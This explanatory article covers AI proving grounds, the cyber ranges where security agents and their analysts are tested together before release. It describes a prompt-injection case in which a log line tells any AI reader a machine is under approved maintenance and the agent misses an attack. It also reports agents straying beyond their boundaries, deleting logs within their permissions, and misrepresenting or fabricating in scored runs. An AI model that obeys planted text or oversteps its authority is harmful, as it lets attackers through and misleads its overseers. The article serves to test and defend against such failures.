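# AI proving grounds: training and testing AI agents with their human operators before release

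## What an AI proving ground is and what it is for

An AI proving ground is a realistic, isolated copy of a workplace. Before an organisation gives AI agents authority over live systems, it uses the proving ground to train and test them under attack, together with the people who will supervise them. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and can change the systems it works on. Its operator is the person who directs, checks or overrides it in daily work. Most of the practice comes from cybersecurity, as does the commercial use of the name.

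Suppose a company's security software raises about 500 alerts a night. Two analysts work the night shift in its security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the company's systems for attacks and responds to them. Most alerts are harmless, caused by things like a mistyped password or a late backup. The company wants an AI agent to do alert triage, which means deciding which alerts show a real attack. The agent will read each alert, look up the related logs, close the harmless alerts and report the rest. Its scope, meaning the systems and actions the company authorises, covers closing alerts and cutting an infected laptop off the network, but excludes servers. If the agent concludes that a server should be taken offline, it must hand the decision to an analyst, which is called an escalation.

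Before granting any of this, the company builds a copy of its network, fills it with simulated staff and traffic, and lets testers attack it. The testers write a scenario in which an intruder with a stolen password works his way from a laptop to the payroll server. Each attempt at the scenario is a run. The testers' own record of what happened, called the ground truth, shows that 10 of the night's 500 alerts come from their attack. The agent reports 12 alerts as attacks, and 9 of those are real. Its recall, the share of real attacks it found, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its reports that were real, is 9 out of 12, or 75%. It missed the tenth because the testers had hidden a line in a log entry to tell any AI reader that the machine was under approved maintenance. Planting text in material the agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt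 injection.

The testers also test the analysts. They replace one of the agent's correct outputs with a seeded error, such as a confident recommendation to disconnect a healthy machine, and watch whether anyone objects. An analyst shows overreliance if she accepts the error but would have rejected the same conclusion when working alone. All night, technical and organisational measures, called containment, keep the staged attack and the agent's reactions away from real systems, whether the company's or anyone else's.

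### From gun ranges to cyber ranges

The name comes from artillery. After the Civil War introduced rifled cannon and ironclad warships, the US Army needed somewhere to test new guns, and in 1874 it opened a proving ground at Sandy Hook, on the New Jersey coast. According to the National Park Service's *Sandy Hook Proving Ground*, the Army chose the site because it was close to industry, rail and shipping but far enough from local people that the testing would not hurt them. The flat beaches also provided a clear field of fire almost four miles long. In 1919 the Army closed the site and moved the work to Aberdeen, Maryland. A proving ground for software should likewise be close enough to real use for the results to be meaningful, but separate enough that a failure does no harm.

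Armies, however, test guns in one place and train troops in another, and computer security began with training people. A cyber range is an isolated network of real or simulated machines for security training and testing, and the big military exercises on these ranges have mostly trained people. Locked Shields, an annual exercise organised by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, had four nations in its first edition. Sixteen years later it had 41 nations and more than 4,000 participants, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). At Cyber Range 14, a training facility in Tallinn, American soldiers spent part of May 2026 defending simulated power and rail networks against Estonian soldiers, according to *Sword 26* (2026) from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The attackers in these exercises are called the red team and the defenders the blue team.

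The copies have become more specific. In NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise late in 2026, about 1,800 soldiers and civilians defended digital versions of their own countries, whereas participants in earlier editions defended an imaginary ally. Because the Irish contingent included 18 people from the national electricity company, its planners chose an attack on the power system. Even in this exercise, AI was "oddly peripheral" to the action, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026).

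Meanwhile, the older term "proving ground", once used for guns, had been applied to autonomous machines. *AFWERX to Establish Proving Ground to Test Autonomous Technologies* (Cooper, 2023) reported such a plan at the US Air Force's innovation arm. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) reported that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended an "AI and Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground" at the Defense Department, beginning with a study of its technical, geographic, security and resourcing needs. Defense One (2025) noted that the Pentagon had no continuous virtual environment of this kind at the time, and Breaking Defense found the recommendation intriguing but vague.

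By late 2026, agents had started to appear on ranges built for people. Crossed Swords, a smaller exercise from the same NATO centre that focuses more on attack, added a training stream in which participants built, deployed and evaluated agents for cyber operations while keeping humans in charge. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (2026) reports this, based on a statement by OpenAI, which supplied the models.

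### What the vendors sell

Three companies sell something close to a full AI proving ground. Their own descriptions are good evidence of what they offer, but not of whether it works.

SimSpace, the company that uses the name "AI proving ground," describes it in *Prove Your AI Agents & Human Operators Can Preempt AI-Fueled Adversaries* as a replica of the customer's environment. The replica has three layers: the infrastructure, the applications and security tools that run on it, and the activity of users, agents and attackers. SimSpace's *AI Proving Grounds Playbook* lists three uses. A developer can train agents on log data from staged attacks, a buyer can test a finished agent, and a security operations center (SOC) can rehearse with agents and analysts as one unit. For the rehearsal, SimSpace proposes attacking the human-agent team with prompt injection and tampered data, scoring the handoffs,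 and then refining the agent's instructions and the escalation steps "until they are flawless," though teams should not count on reaching that point.

The argument for rehearsing this way is that testing people and tools separately doesn't show how they perform together under pressure. SimSpace (2026) calls this the "Train / Test Gap", and it matches the army's old division between testing guns and exercising troops. In June 2026, SimSpace, Corelight, Dropzone AI, SCYTHE and Sondera formed an industry group around the idea (SimSpace, *Leading Cybersecurity Software Companies Launch AI Proving Grounds Consortium*, 2026). SimSpace's chief executive was the main organiser, and a SimSpace survey of overconfident security leaders was part of the case for the group. All five members are security software companies, so the consortium is no substitute for an independent test body.

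Cloud Range announced its AI Validation Range in February 2026 as a contained range where customers could train agents and measure them beside human defenders, with the same scenarios, tools and pressures. This is the description in Help Net Security's *Cloud Range launches AI Validation Range to safely test and secure AI*. The official launch followed in September, after incidents in which agents had gone beyond their intended boundaries and reached outside systems. With it came a framework whose five steps spell PROVE, set out in Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders*:

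1. Prepare & Train: define the AI's role and boundaries, and prepare it for the workflows and decisions it will meet.
2. Risk-Assess: work out its access, authority and autonomy, and the harm it could do with them.
3. Operationally Test: put it under realistic, unexpected and hostile conditions.
4. Validate & Benchmark: measure accuracy, consistency and limitations, and judge whether the evidence supports readiness.
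5. Evaluate & Evolve: test again as models, threats, workflows and permissions change.

The five steps are in a sensible order, but Cloud Range gives no threshold for "ready" in the announcement, and all five are about the AI. Analysts are included in a separate comparison, in which a customer can try a task with the AI, with people, and with both. Debbie Gordon, the company's chief executive, said at the launch that "a successful test is not the same thing as proven readiness". She is right, and this also applies to tests on Cloud Range's own range.

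Hack The Box, which trains security staff on practice targets, launched its AI Range in December 2025. *Hack The Box launches the world's first AI cyber range* (Ophie, 2025) presented it as a place to evaluate agents and human operators side by side. "World's first" is doubtful, because a competitor, CybExer (2025), had advertised AI testing inside its own cyber range that June. *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* (Help Net Security) describes the Enterprise Edition of October 2026, which scores the agent and the operator separately. The agent is scored against a defined job role, with a pass or fail for each environment and a record over time. The operator is scored on whether she spots errors in the agent's reasoning and knows when to intervene and when to leave it alone.

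None of these announcements includes evidence that an agent which did well on the range went on to do well in a customer's SOC.

### How it differs from other ways of testing an agent

The company with the 500 alerts could test its agent more cheaply on a fixed benchmark of 500 stored alerts with an answer key. This is quick and repeatable, and it allows a fair comparison between competing agents. But stored alerts stay the same whatever the agent does. On the range, when the agent cuts off a laptop, the intruder tries another one and the next hour's alerts change. A contest that Hack The Box held in April 2025 gives some idea of how much this can matter. Ophie reported that AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges, about level with 403 human teams, but fell far behind on the multi-step ones. Those models are now old, and the size of the gap has probably changed. Even so, a score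 on single steps is not a reliable measure of how an agent would handle a whole night's work.

In a red-team exercise, skilled attackers look for any way to make the agent misbehave, and one success is enough. If they find that a line in a log entry can keep the agent from detecting an attack, they can write their report without knowing how the agent handles the other 499 alerts or whether an analyst would have noticed. A proving ground needs such attackers, but it also needs the routine parts of the shift and the two analysts.

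A reinforcement-learning environment can look identical to a proving ground, but its purpose is to change the agent, while a proving ground should produce a decision about whether to trust the agent, and with what. In reinforcement learning, software scores each run and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The alert agent might go through thousands of simulated nights, gaining points for catching real attacks and losing them for false alarms, with no analyst present. SimSpace offers both reinforcement learning and validation inside its ranges. This is convenient, but an agent that has trained on the test scenarios may pass because it has learnt them.

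The last alternative is a trial on live systems. Its mildest form is shadow mode, in which the agent runs on live data but its decisions have no effect. After that, the company might let it act on a few tasks while an analyst checks everything. US Army Cyber Command is doing something like this. Its task force began developing agents in April 2026. It trained them and ran them in a sandbox before letting them onto the Army's part of the Defense Department network, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Each machine team now checks in daily with a human team, which reviews its work and retrains it where needed, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI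 equilibrium* (2026). The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that none of the agents had strayed yet.

That is encouraging, but it is a commander's summary of closely supervised work. Live data is messy in ways that no copy fully reproduces, but a serious attack may not come during the trial, and the alert company can hardly stage one against its real payroll server to see what the agent would do.

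### Three separate claims

The company wants evidence that the agent can do the job, that the operators can supervise it, and that the agent and operators together do better than the current arrangement. Testing the agent alone would leave the last two claims untested.

The company might consider the agent good enough for the job after the run in which it found 9 of the 10 real alerts. The alert it missed is among the 488 it closed, with a note about approved maintenance. The analysts have time to recheck 50 closed alerts, picked at random, so their chance of opening the missed one is about one in ten, and they would still have to disagree with the note. For an even chance of opening it, they would have to recheck 244 alerts, which is half the work the agent was supposed to take off them. So although the agent can do the job, the operators cannot supervise it, at least not by rechecking a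 random sample.

Suppose they recheck all 488 and find the missing attack. Supervision has worked, but they have done nearly the whole night's triage themselves and read the agent's explanations as well. If they used to finish at four in the morning and now finish at seven, the company is worse off than before it bought the agent, because the intruder has had three more hours near the payroll server.

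A good team result can also hide bad supervision. Suppose the analysts used to find 7 of 10 attacks on their own. With the agent, the team finds 9, but the analysts approve whatever the agent shows them, so nobody is supervising it. An agent can also help the team even if it performs poorly alone. One that finds only 4 of 10 attacks would fail most job tests, but it would be worth having if those 4 included the 3 that the analysts keep missing.

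Hack The Box's two scores match the claims about the agent's competence and the operators' supervision, but its October announcement describes no score for the pair. Cloud Range's comparison of AI, people and both comes closer to testing the claim about the team. The US Air Force has also compared work with and without AI in its DASH experiments on air battle management, and NATO's Tallinn centre tried a much rougher version at Crossed Swords in 2025. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025) describes how participants planned cyber operations first without AI and then with it, using freely available language models on a single server of limited power. The two organisers reported that the AI produced in seconds material that would have taken hours to compile, and that checking it and finding the gaps took expertise. They reported no scores for the plans, and because everyone planned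 without AI first, practice alone could have improved the second round.

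## Setting the agent's job, its authority and the pass mark

The company has to write down what the agent will do in the copy of the network before anyone builds it. From here on, the example covers a full day instead of one night. The agent sorts 1,000 alerts, 10 of which come from real attacks. It may isolate a workstation (cut it off from the network) on its own, but it needs an analyst's approval to isolate a server. Two analysts supervise each shift.

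That is too vague for a tester to score a run with. Suppose the agent isolates an old desktop computer that the inventory lists as a workstation. Somebody once turned it into the controller for the door badges, so half the staff can no longer get into the building. The job description has to settle beforehand whether this breaks the agent's rule, for instance by defining a server as any machine on a named list, and someone then has to check the list.

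### Tasks, permissions and the cost of mistakes

Tasks and permissions need separate entries, because an agent can often do far more than its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the privileges its task requires, an explicit list of prohibited actions, and no write access to logs. For powerful actions, they recommend issuing credentials only when the agent needs them. The alert agent would then hold no credential for isolating servers until an analyst approved a particular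 request.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is how freely it decides when and how to do them. An agent that follows a fixed procedure but can reach every server has little autonomy and a very large action-space. It may behave well for months and still do great damage if an attacker takes control of it. IMDA published the framework in January and updated it in May with case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

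For each action, the company then records what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it. For the alert agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an alert as an attack | A few minutes of an analyst's time | Yes | Agent |
| Close an alert as harmless | An intruder stays in the network | Only if someone reopens the alert in time | Agent |
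| Isolate a workstation | One employee cannot work for a while | Yes, within minutes | Agent |
| Isolate a server | Payroll or orders stop for everyone | The connection, yes; the lost business, no | Analyst |
| Delete logs or change its own permissions | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | No | Nobody: the agent may not do it |

Closing an alert is probably the most dangerous action on the list, even though one click reverses it, because nobody has a reason to reopen a closed alert and the agent closes more than 900 a day. If the company required approval for each closure, analysts would be back to reviewing every alert themselves, so it has to control this risk by testing how many attacks the agent misses.

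Waiting for approval can also do harm. If an intruder is copying the payroll database at three in the morning and the analyst takes twenty minutes to answer, the agent can follow its rules and still let the data be stolen. The job description should therefore say what the agent does when nobody answers. The agent might call the second analyst after five minutes and then a manager, and never treat silence as consent. A company could reasonably let the agent treat silence as consent for one or two servers whose data matter more than their uptime, but it should decide this before the test so that testers know which behaviour to mark as wrong.

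The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. They also want agents to stop and escalate in uncertain situations. These recommendations conflict if the agent judges whether a situation is uncertain. An agent that believes a planted note about approved maintenance may have no doubts, so it would close the alert without asking anyone. Most triggers should therefore be facts that other software can check: the machine is on the server list, the account belongs to an administrator, or the agent has isolated more than five workstations in an hour. IMDA also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its work, and keeping each request short enough for a person to take in. An analyst who gets four pages of raw log with every request will soon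 approve requests without reading them.

### Levels of autonomy

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels of autonomy for SOC work, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars:

- Level 0: analysts do everything by hand.
- Level 1: the software ranks alerts and recommends steps, and analysts make every decision.
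- Level 2: the software prepares responses and starts routine ones, but waits for approval before critical actions. One of their examples is a system that waits for an analyst before it isolates a critical server.
- Level 3: the agent carries out defined tasks alone, such as isolating infected machines, and analysts step in for exceptions.
- Level 4: the agent runs the whole process and analysts audit it from time to time.

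On this scale, the company's agent is at Level 3 for workstations and Level 2 for servers. Levels therefore make more sense for actions than for agents, since a buyer told only that a product is "Level 3" wouldn't know which actions that level covers.

To choose a level, Mohsin and colleagues offer a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is the agent's autonomy, C and R are the task's complexity and risk, and T is the trust the agent has earned, all on a scale from 0 to 1. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on complexity and risk. Trust is a weighted average of how well the agent explains itself, how well it has performed, and how certain it is.

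High trust can cancel risk in this formula. Suppose the company sets both weights to 0.5, and gives isolating the payroll server a complexity of 0.5 and a risk of 0.9. With no trust, autonomy comes out at 0.3, which is Level 1. With trust at 0.9, it comes out at 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.93, which is Level 4. Isolating a workstation, with the same complexity but a risk of only 0.3, gets 0.96. Once the agent has a good record, the two scores are nearly the same, even though losing the payroll server would do as much harm as before. The formula also leaves out reversibility, although a company could include it in R.

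The six agencies' advice is better on this point. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. They also favour widening an agent's autonomy in stages. These recommendations fit together if an action's impact and reversibility set the maximum autonomy the agent can have for it, and how close the agent gets to that maximum depends on its record. The alert agent might start at Level 1 for everything, then work up to Level 3 for workstations but only Level 2 for servers.

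The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the alert agent, because missing an attack is not a low-risk mistake. The company is giving an agent riskier work than the agencies advise, so it has good reason to set a demanding test.

### The pass marks

Each run simulates one full day, and the company requires the team to meet all three of these marks:

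| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Team recall: the share of real attacks that the agent and the analysts find between them | At least 90% |
| Unauthorised server isolation: runs in which the agent isolates a server without approval | Fewer than 1% of runs |
| Seeded errors that the analysts catch | At least 70% |

The figures are illustrative, and no standard prescribes them, but there is some reasoning behind each.

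Recall is measured for the whole team because an agent alone could reach 100% by reporting every alert as an attack. The analysts would then have to check every alert themselves, and they used to find only 7 attacks in 10. The pass mark for catching seeded errors is also based on the team's recall. If the agent finds 7 attacks in 10 and the analysts catch 70% of its misses, the team finds 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 9.1, just over the pass mark for recall. If they catch only 10% of the misses, the team finds 7.3. This assumes that analysts are as good at spotting a wrongly closed alert as a wrong recommendation on their screen. They may well not be, so the testers should plant both kinds of error.

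The limit on server isolation applies even though the agent has no credential for it, because the run tests the access controls as well as the agent. Somebody may have left an administrator's password in a script, or left a server off the list. Even a rate just under 1% could mean three wrongful shutdowns a year, and a handful of clean runs would not be enough to show that the rate is that low.

The company sets no pass mark for precision, because precision on the range would not carry over to real work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. In the company's test the share is 1%, a hundred times higher. If the agent finds 90% of attacks and wrongly reports 1% of harmless alerts, on the test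 day it reports 9 real attacks and about 10 harmless alerts, so its precision is 47%. At the rate in that SOC, 10,000 alerts would contain one attack and produce about 100 false reports, so the same agent's precision would fall below 1%. A limit on false reports per shift would carry over better.

Testers still have good reason to make attacks more frequent in the test than they are at work. If 0.01% of alerts are attacks, a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would see one attack every ten days on average, and a test with ten attacks would take over three months. But analysts who see ten attacks a day are probably more watchful than analysts who see one every ten days, so even the team's recall may look better in the test than it will at work.

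The company sets the pass marks before anyone sees results, because afterwards someone can always argue for changing them. Suppose the team finds 43 of 50 attacks over five runs, or 86%. The manager who bought the agent objects that one scenario, in which the team missed all four attacks, was unrealistic. Without it the score is 43 of 46, or 93%, and the agent passes. He may be right, but nobody would have examined that scenario so closely if the team had scored 92%, and nobody is looking for unrealistic scenarios among those the team passed. So the company also decides in advance which scenarios to use, what counts as catching an error, and how to treat a run that crashes halfway. If a mark turns out to be a bad choice, the company can change it and test again on new scenarios.

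### Holding an agent to a human standard

An organisation can hold agents to the standard it already uses for people rather than invent a new one. Hack The Box does this when it scores agents against job roles, and US Army Cyber Command does it for a whole workforce of agents. Its Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people, builds agents for existing work roles such as data engineer and host analyst. Lt. Gen. Eubank, the commander, described the process in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). Each agent has a work role and a job qualification record. It trains, then goes on a mission while a human watches. When it makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and it retrains.

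Eubank told a conference that agents train "to the same standard that humans get trained", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). The task force had built and trained agents in about 45 days, and the command already had 17 "agentic mission elements". Humans remained responsible for all risk. The Vanguard USA reported that in October the Army was still working out which response actions agents might take, so meeting the training standard has not yet given agents much authority.

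This order of work is sensible, and treating a new agent as a beginner is a good default. But the only evidence is the commander's descriptions, which include no pass mark and no count of agents that failed. Eubank also overstated how well roles prevent rogue behaviour when he said that every agent trains in one, "so there's no rogue things going on here". A work role describes what an agent has learnt to do, but only its permissions limit what else it can do.

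Air traffic control offers a better-documented case. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, put agents through exercises from NATS's course for new trainees. The course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulator, set in a fictional airspace called Medway. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe how they adapted it in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Agents could practise on these exercises at will, but the exam exercises stayed hidden, as they do for trainees. In the exam, each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour simulations while an instructor graded it on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then read the reports and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and a candidate needs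 "satisfactory" in all of them to pass.

Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn largely from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths by optimisation. Neither passed. After its developers had revised it, Hawk took the exam again in August. In this table, "yes" means that the assessor found the agent satisfactory:

| Attempt | Safety | Planning | Controlling | Coordination |
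|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |

The safety grades are the best argument for human standards. Controllers on this course must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Hawk did so throughout and would have received full marks from a simple count of violations, but the assessor failed it for one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft safe even if no further instruction follows. If one aircraft has to climb through another's path, the controller first stops it 1,000 feet below the other and lets it go higher only when the way is clear. An instructor knows to look for this habit, but a software team writing its own benchmark might not think of it.

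One weakness of human marking is that markers disagree. When at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, the average correlation between their scores was 0.59. Carvell and colleagues call this agreement strong, but "moderate" would be fairer. They did find that instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. The scheme also has no fixed pass mark and leaves the assessor to weigh the evidence. This works for a college with experienced assessors backed by a regulator, but a company whose manager is eager to release a new agent is safer with a numerical pass mark.

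Project Bluebird's agents failed their initial test, but the team wrote in an account published by the air traffic industry body CANSO that "a pass or fail wasn't the aim". That is fair for a research project, which learns from a failure and tries again, but a company about to hand over authority cannot decide after the test that passing was not the aim. Hawk's improvement also needs some caution, because its developers had the assessor's comments from January and the August exam appears to have used the same three exercises.

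The main objection to using human exams for AI agents is that they test only a sample of the job. A driving test takes well under an hour and may include no rain, no motorway and no child running after a ball. It works because people who have the skills it tests tend to have the other skills that driving requires. Nobody knows whether the same is true of AI agents, and there are reasons to doubt it. An exam for security analysts does not need to test whether candidates would obey an order hidden in a log entry, because no sensible person would. The alert agent could pass that exam with distinction and still obey such an order. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say more generally that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents.

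Project Bluebird's exam was also narrower than the one trainees take. It left out communication, because agents sent instructions through software instead of by radio, and human factors, which include how a trainee copes with her own mistakes. A pass would therefore have shown less about Hawk than it does about a trainee. Carvell and colleagues give no comparable grades for trainees, who may fail on safety just as often, so Hawk's mixed grades don't establish that skills are more uneven in machines than in people. The objection probably applies more strongly to agents built on language models, which are harder for developers to inspect than Hawk's written rules.

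Copying an agent adds to the problem because the copies share the same blind spots, whereas one human analyst may notice what another misses. Agents also work fast. According to Ceder, Eubank said in October that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that pace, an agent checked daily does three months' worth of human work between checks. Retraining is awkward too because, unlike a soldier who learns from a mistake and is still the soldier who qualified, a retrained agent is a changed system whose old grades may no longer apply.

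The exam is still worth giving, because an agent that cannot manage a junior analyst's exercises is probably not ready for the job, and its developers can learn why from the examiner's report, as they did with Hawk. A pass can be less informative, so it needs other evidence to support it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) presents the NATS course as a complement to broader testing on real traffic data. For another Bluebird agent, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) sets out a plan to mark interpretability alongside safety, planning and coordination. The alert company could start with its junior analysts' exercises and then add tests that no person would need, such as orders hidden in log entries, or the same alert worded five different ways.

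## Building a realistic copy of the workplace

Once the job description and pass marks are settled, the alert company can build its copy. It has to start with the machines, because simulated staff need accounts to log in with, and accounts need machines. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish team's tests of software agents that defend a network, and its appendix lists the problems the team had in building such a copy.

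### The layers, from the bottom up

The bottom layer consists of the machines and the network between them. The Swedish network had 37 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Most ran Windows, and a shared firewall connected the four parts of the network. The cyber range saves a snapshot of the whole network so that every run can start from the same state. The alert company's copy must include the laptops, the payroll server and the old desktop that controls the door badges. The company's inventory lists that desktop as a workstation, so if the company builds the copy from the inventory, the agent will be able to isolate the desktop there without locking anyone out.

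The next parts to copy are the identity systems and security tools: the directory of accounts, the administrators' rights, and the software that raises alerts and carries out the agent's commands. Small mistakes in copying these can change what the agent sees. In the first version of the Swedish network, the command that isolated a machine also cut its connection to the monitoring system, so the agent could no longer monitor any machine it isolated. Some commands failed because a queue was full, but the agent continued as if they had worked. The copy should reproduce failures like these if the company's own tools have them.

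Simulated users form the third layer. Without them, nearly every unusual event in the copy would come from the attacker, and triage would be far too easy.

The fourth layer is the attacks. The Swedish team used Lore, a program that breaks into networks automatically. At one stage a fault left Lore barely attacking, and the team credited their agents with stopping the attacks. They discovered the fault only when an "agent" that did nothing also scored very well. From then on they began each day by having Lore attack an undefended network. Every proving ground should include this check, which takes little effort. A scripted attack is enough to show that the copy works, but a serious test also needs attackers who adapt to the agent.

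Finally, the company needs a recorder to supply the ground truth. Lore logs each success and failure in the range's administration layer, outside the network under attack. The recorder should also log what the simulated users, the agent and the analysts do, using one clock, so the company can tell whether an analyst approved a shutdown before or after the intruder reached the server.

The agent's own report can't replace this record. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support desk at Uber in which software checks the final state of the orders and refunds and ignores what the agent writes about them. When only the outcome counted, about 40% of the rewarded runs still misrepresented a constraint and about 4% contained fabrications, though the paper doesn't explain how these were counted. The alert company should therefore record the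 agent's steps and stated reasons as well as which alerts it closed.

### Simulation or emulation

A builder can imitate the machines by simulating or emulating them. A simulation is a program that stores a few facts about each machine and updates them according to rules. An emulation runs real operating systems and applications on virtual machines.

CybORG is a popular simulator for training defensive agents. In its best-known scenario, the agent's whole view of the network is 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines (*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, 2026). Ordinary staff appear as a single "green agent" that generates false alarms (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). An agent can learn from this scenario which machines to protect first. But nobody could use it to test whether the alert agent believes a planted note about approved maintenance, because it has no log where the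 note could be planted.

Simulation is attractive because it is fast. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, trained attacking agents on a small office network. Training took 7 to 20 days in emulation, because every action had to actually run and the network had to reset after each attempt. In a simulator that their software generated from recordings of the emulated network, training took 6 to 26 minutes on average, depending on the learning method.

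But making good enough recordings took about as long as training the agent in emulation. Ten days of random actions were not enough. Li and colleagues then alternated between the two environments, training the agent for 35.5 hours in emulation, half an hour in the simulator, about another hour in emulation, and four minutes in the simulator. The agent reached the top score after about 37 hours of training, instead of a week or more.

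| | Simulation | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thousands of runs in minutes or hours | Close to real time, plus resets |
| Main cost | Writing the rules and checking them | Computers, software and staff to maintain them |
| What it can reveal | Whether a strategy holds up across many variations | How agents and analysts handle real logs, delays, failed commands and planted text |

Agents can also learn the quirks of a simulator. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a workshop of 25 specialists. They complained of "magic" observations, which are facts that the simulator gives the agent but no real monitoring tool could, such as whether an intruder controls a given machine. Many simulators also make the attacker, the users and the defender take turns, whereas a real intruder can act while the analyst is still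 working.

Agents often perform worse when they are moved from the environment they trained in to another. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) reports that early CybORG agents failed to transfer from simulation to emulation in about a third of cases, on a network of only three machines. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attacking agents between simulators. One agent won 99.1% of its runs in its original simulator but 47.4% in a second, even though the researchers had translated its observations and actions into a common format. They then added a neural network that made the two simulators look more alike to the agent. This shrank the gap by 70%, but only because the agent's win rate in the original simulator fell to 60.5%. Its win rate in the second stayed about the same, at 45.2%.

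All of these agents were trained by reinforcement learning on input in a fixed format. Language models read ordinary text and may cope better with a change of surroundings, but these experiments don't show it. The alert company can use a simulator for practice and for trying many variations, but it should base its release decision on emulation, where the agent reads the same kind of logs it will read at work.

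### Simulated users

GHOSTS, a program from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, fills a network with simulated characters that operate real applications. A simulated clerk, for example, opens an actual browser, which produces real network traffic. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes how its team prepared such characters for a model industrial network. The team defined each character's role, what someone in that role would know, when and for how long the character acts, and whom the character deals with. This produced five roles, two of them victims of the attack. The latest version of GHOSTS can use generative AI to choose what a character does. This adds variety, but it also makes runs of the same scenario differ, so agents are harder to compare.

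Droids, a lighter framework from the defence company Thales, builds a simulated user's day from three kinds of job. Primitive jobs do one thing, such as opening a file on a server. Stochastic jobs randomise details such as what the user does next and how long she waits. Composite jobs run other jobs in sequence or at the same time. For example, a composite job might have a payroll clerk browse the web at random intervals all morning while also opening salary files on the server. The simulated attacker is built from the same kinds of job, so automated behaviour alone doesn't distinguish him from the simulated users.

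Some platforms also let the trainer change users' behaviour during an exercise, as *ACTING* (2026) describes for a system that links cyber ranges. The alert company could have thirty employees mistype their passwords just as the intruder logs in.

In the Swedish experiment, the defending agents did much worse when the network included simulated users. With no attacker present, the average chance of a false alert per time step, for each type of attack step, was 1.7% without users and 3.3% with them. The team scored each run by adding the harm from the attack to the disruption from the defence, so a higher score was worse. Against an attacker heading straight for the payroll machine, the agents' scores were between 80% and 109% higher with users present, mainly because the agents shut down or isolated more machines in response to false alerts. The best agent's average score was 3,214 without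 users and 5,812 with them.

Five people with experience in log analysis also defended the populated network. The three who faced this attacker had an average penalty of 2,956, about half the agent's. Doing nothing would have brought a slightly lower penalty, 2,883, because this attacker took few valuable machines and every defensive action added to the penalty. Against an attacker that roamed more widely, the penalty was 10,875 for doing nothing, 8,597 for the best agent and 2,875 for the other two people. Five people are too few for a firm comparison, but a test in the empty network would clearly have overstated the agents' performance.

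At first the simulated users could also switch machines on, and they kept restarting the ones the agent had shut down. The team removed this ability to keep the experiment manageable. The alert company should probably leave it in, because an employee whose laptop shuts down will restart it or call the night shift to complain.

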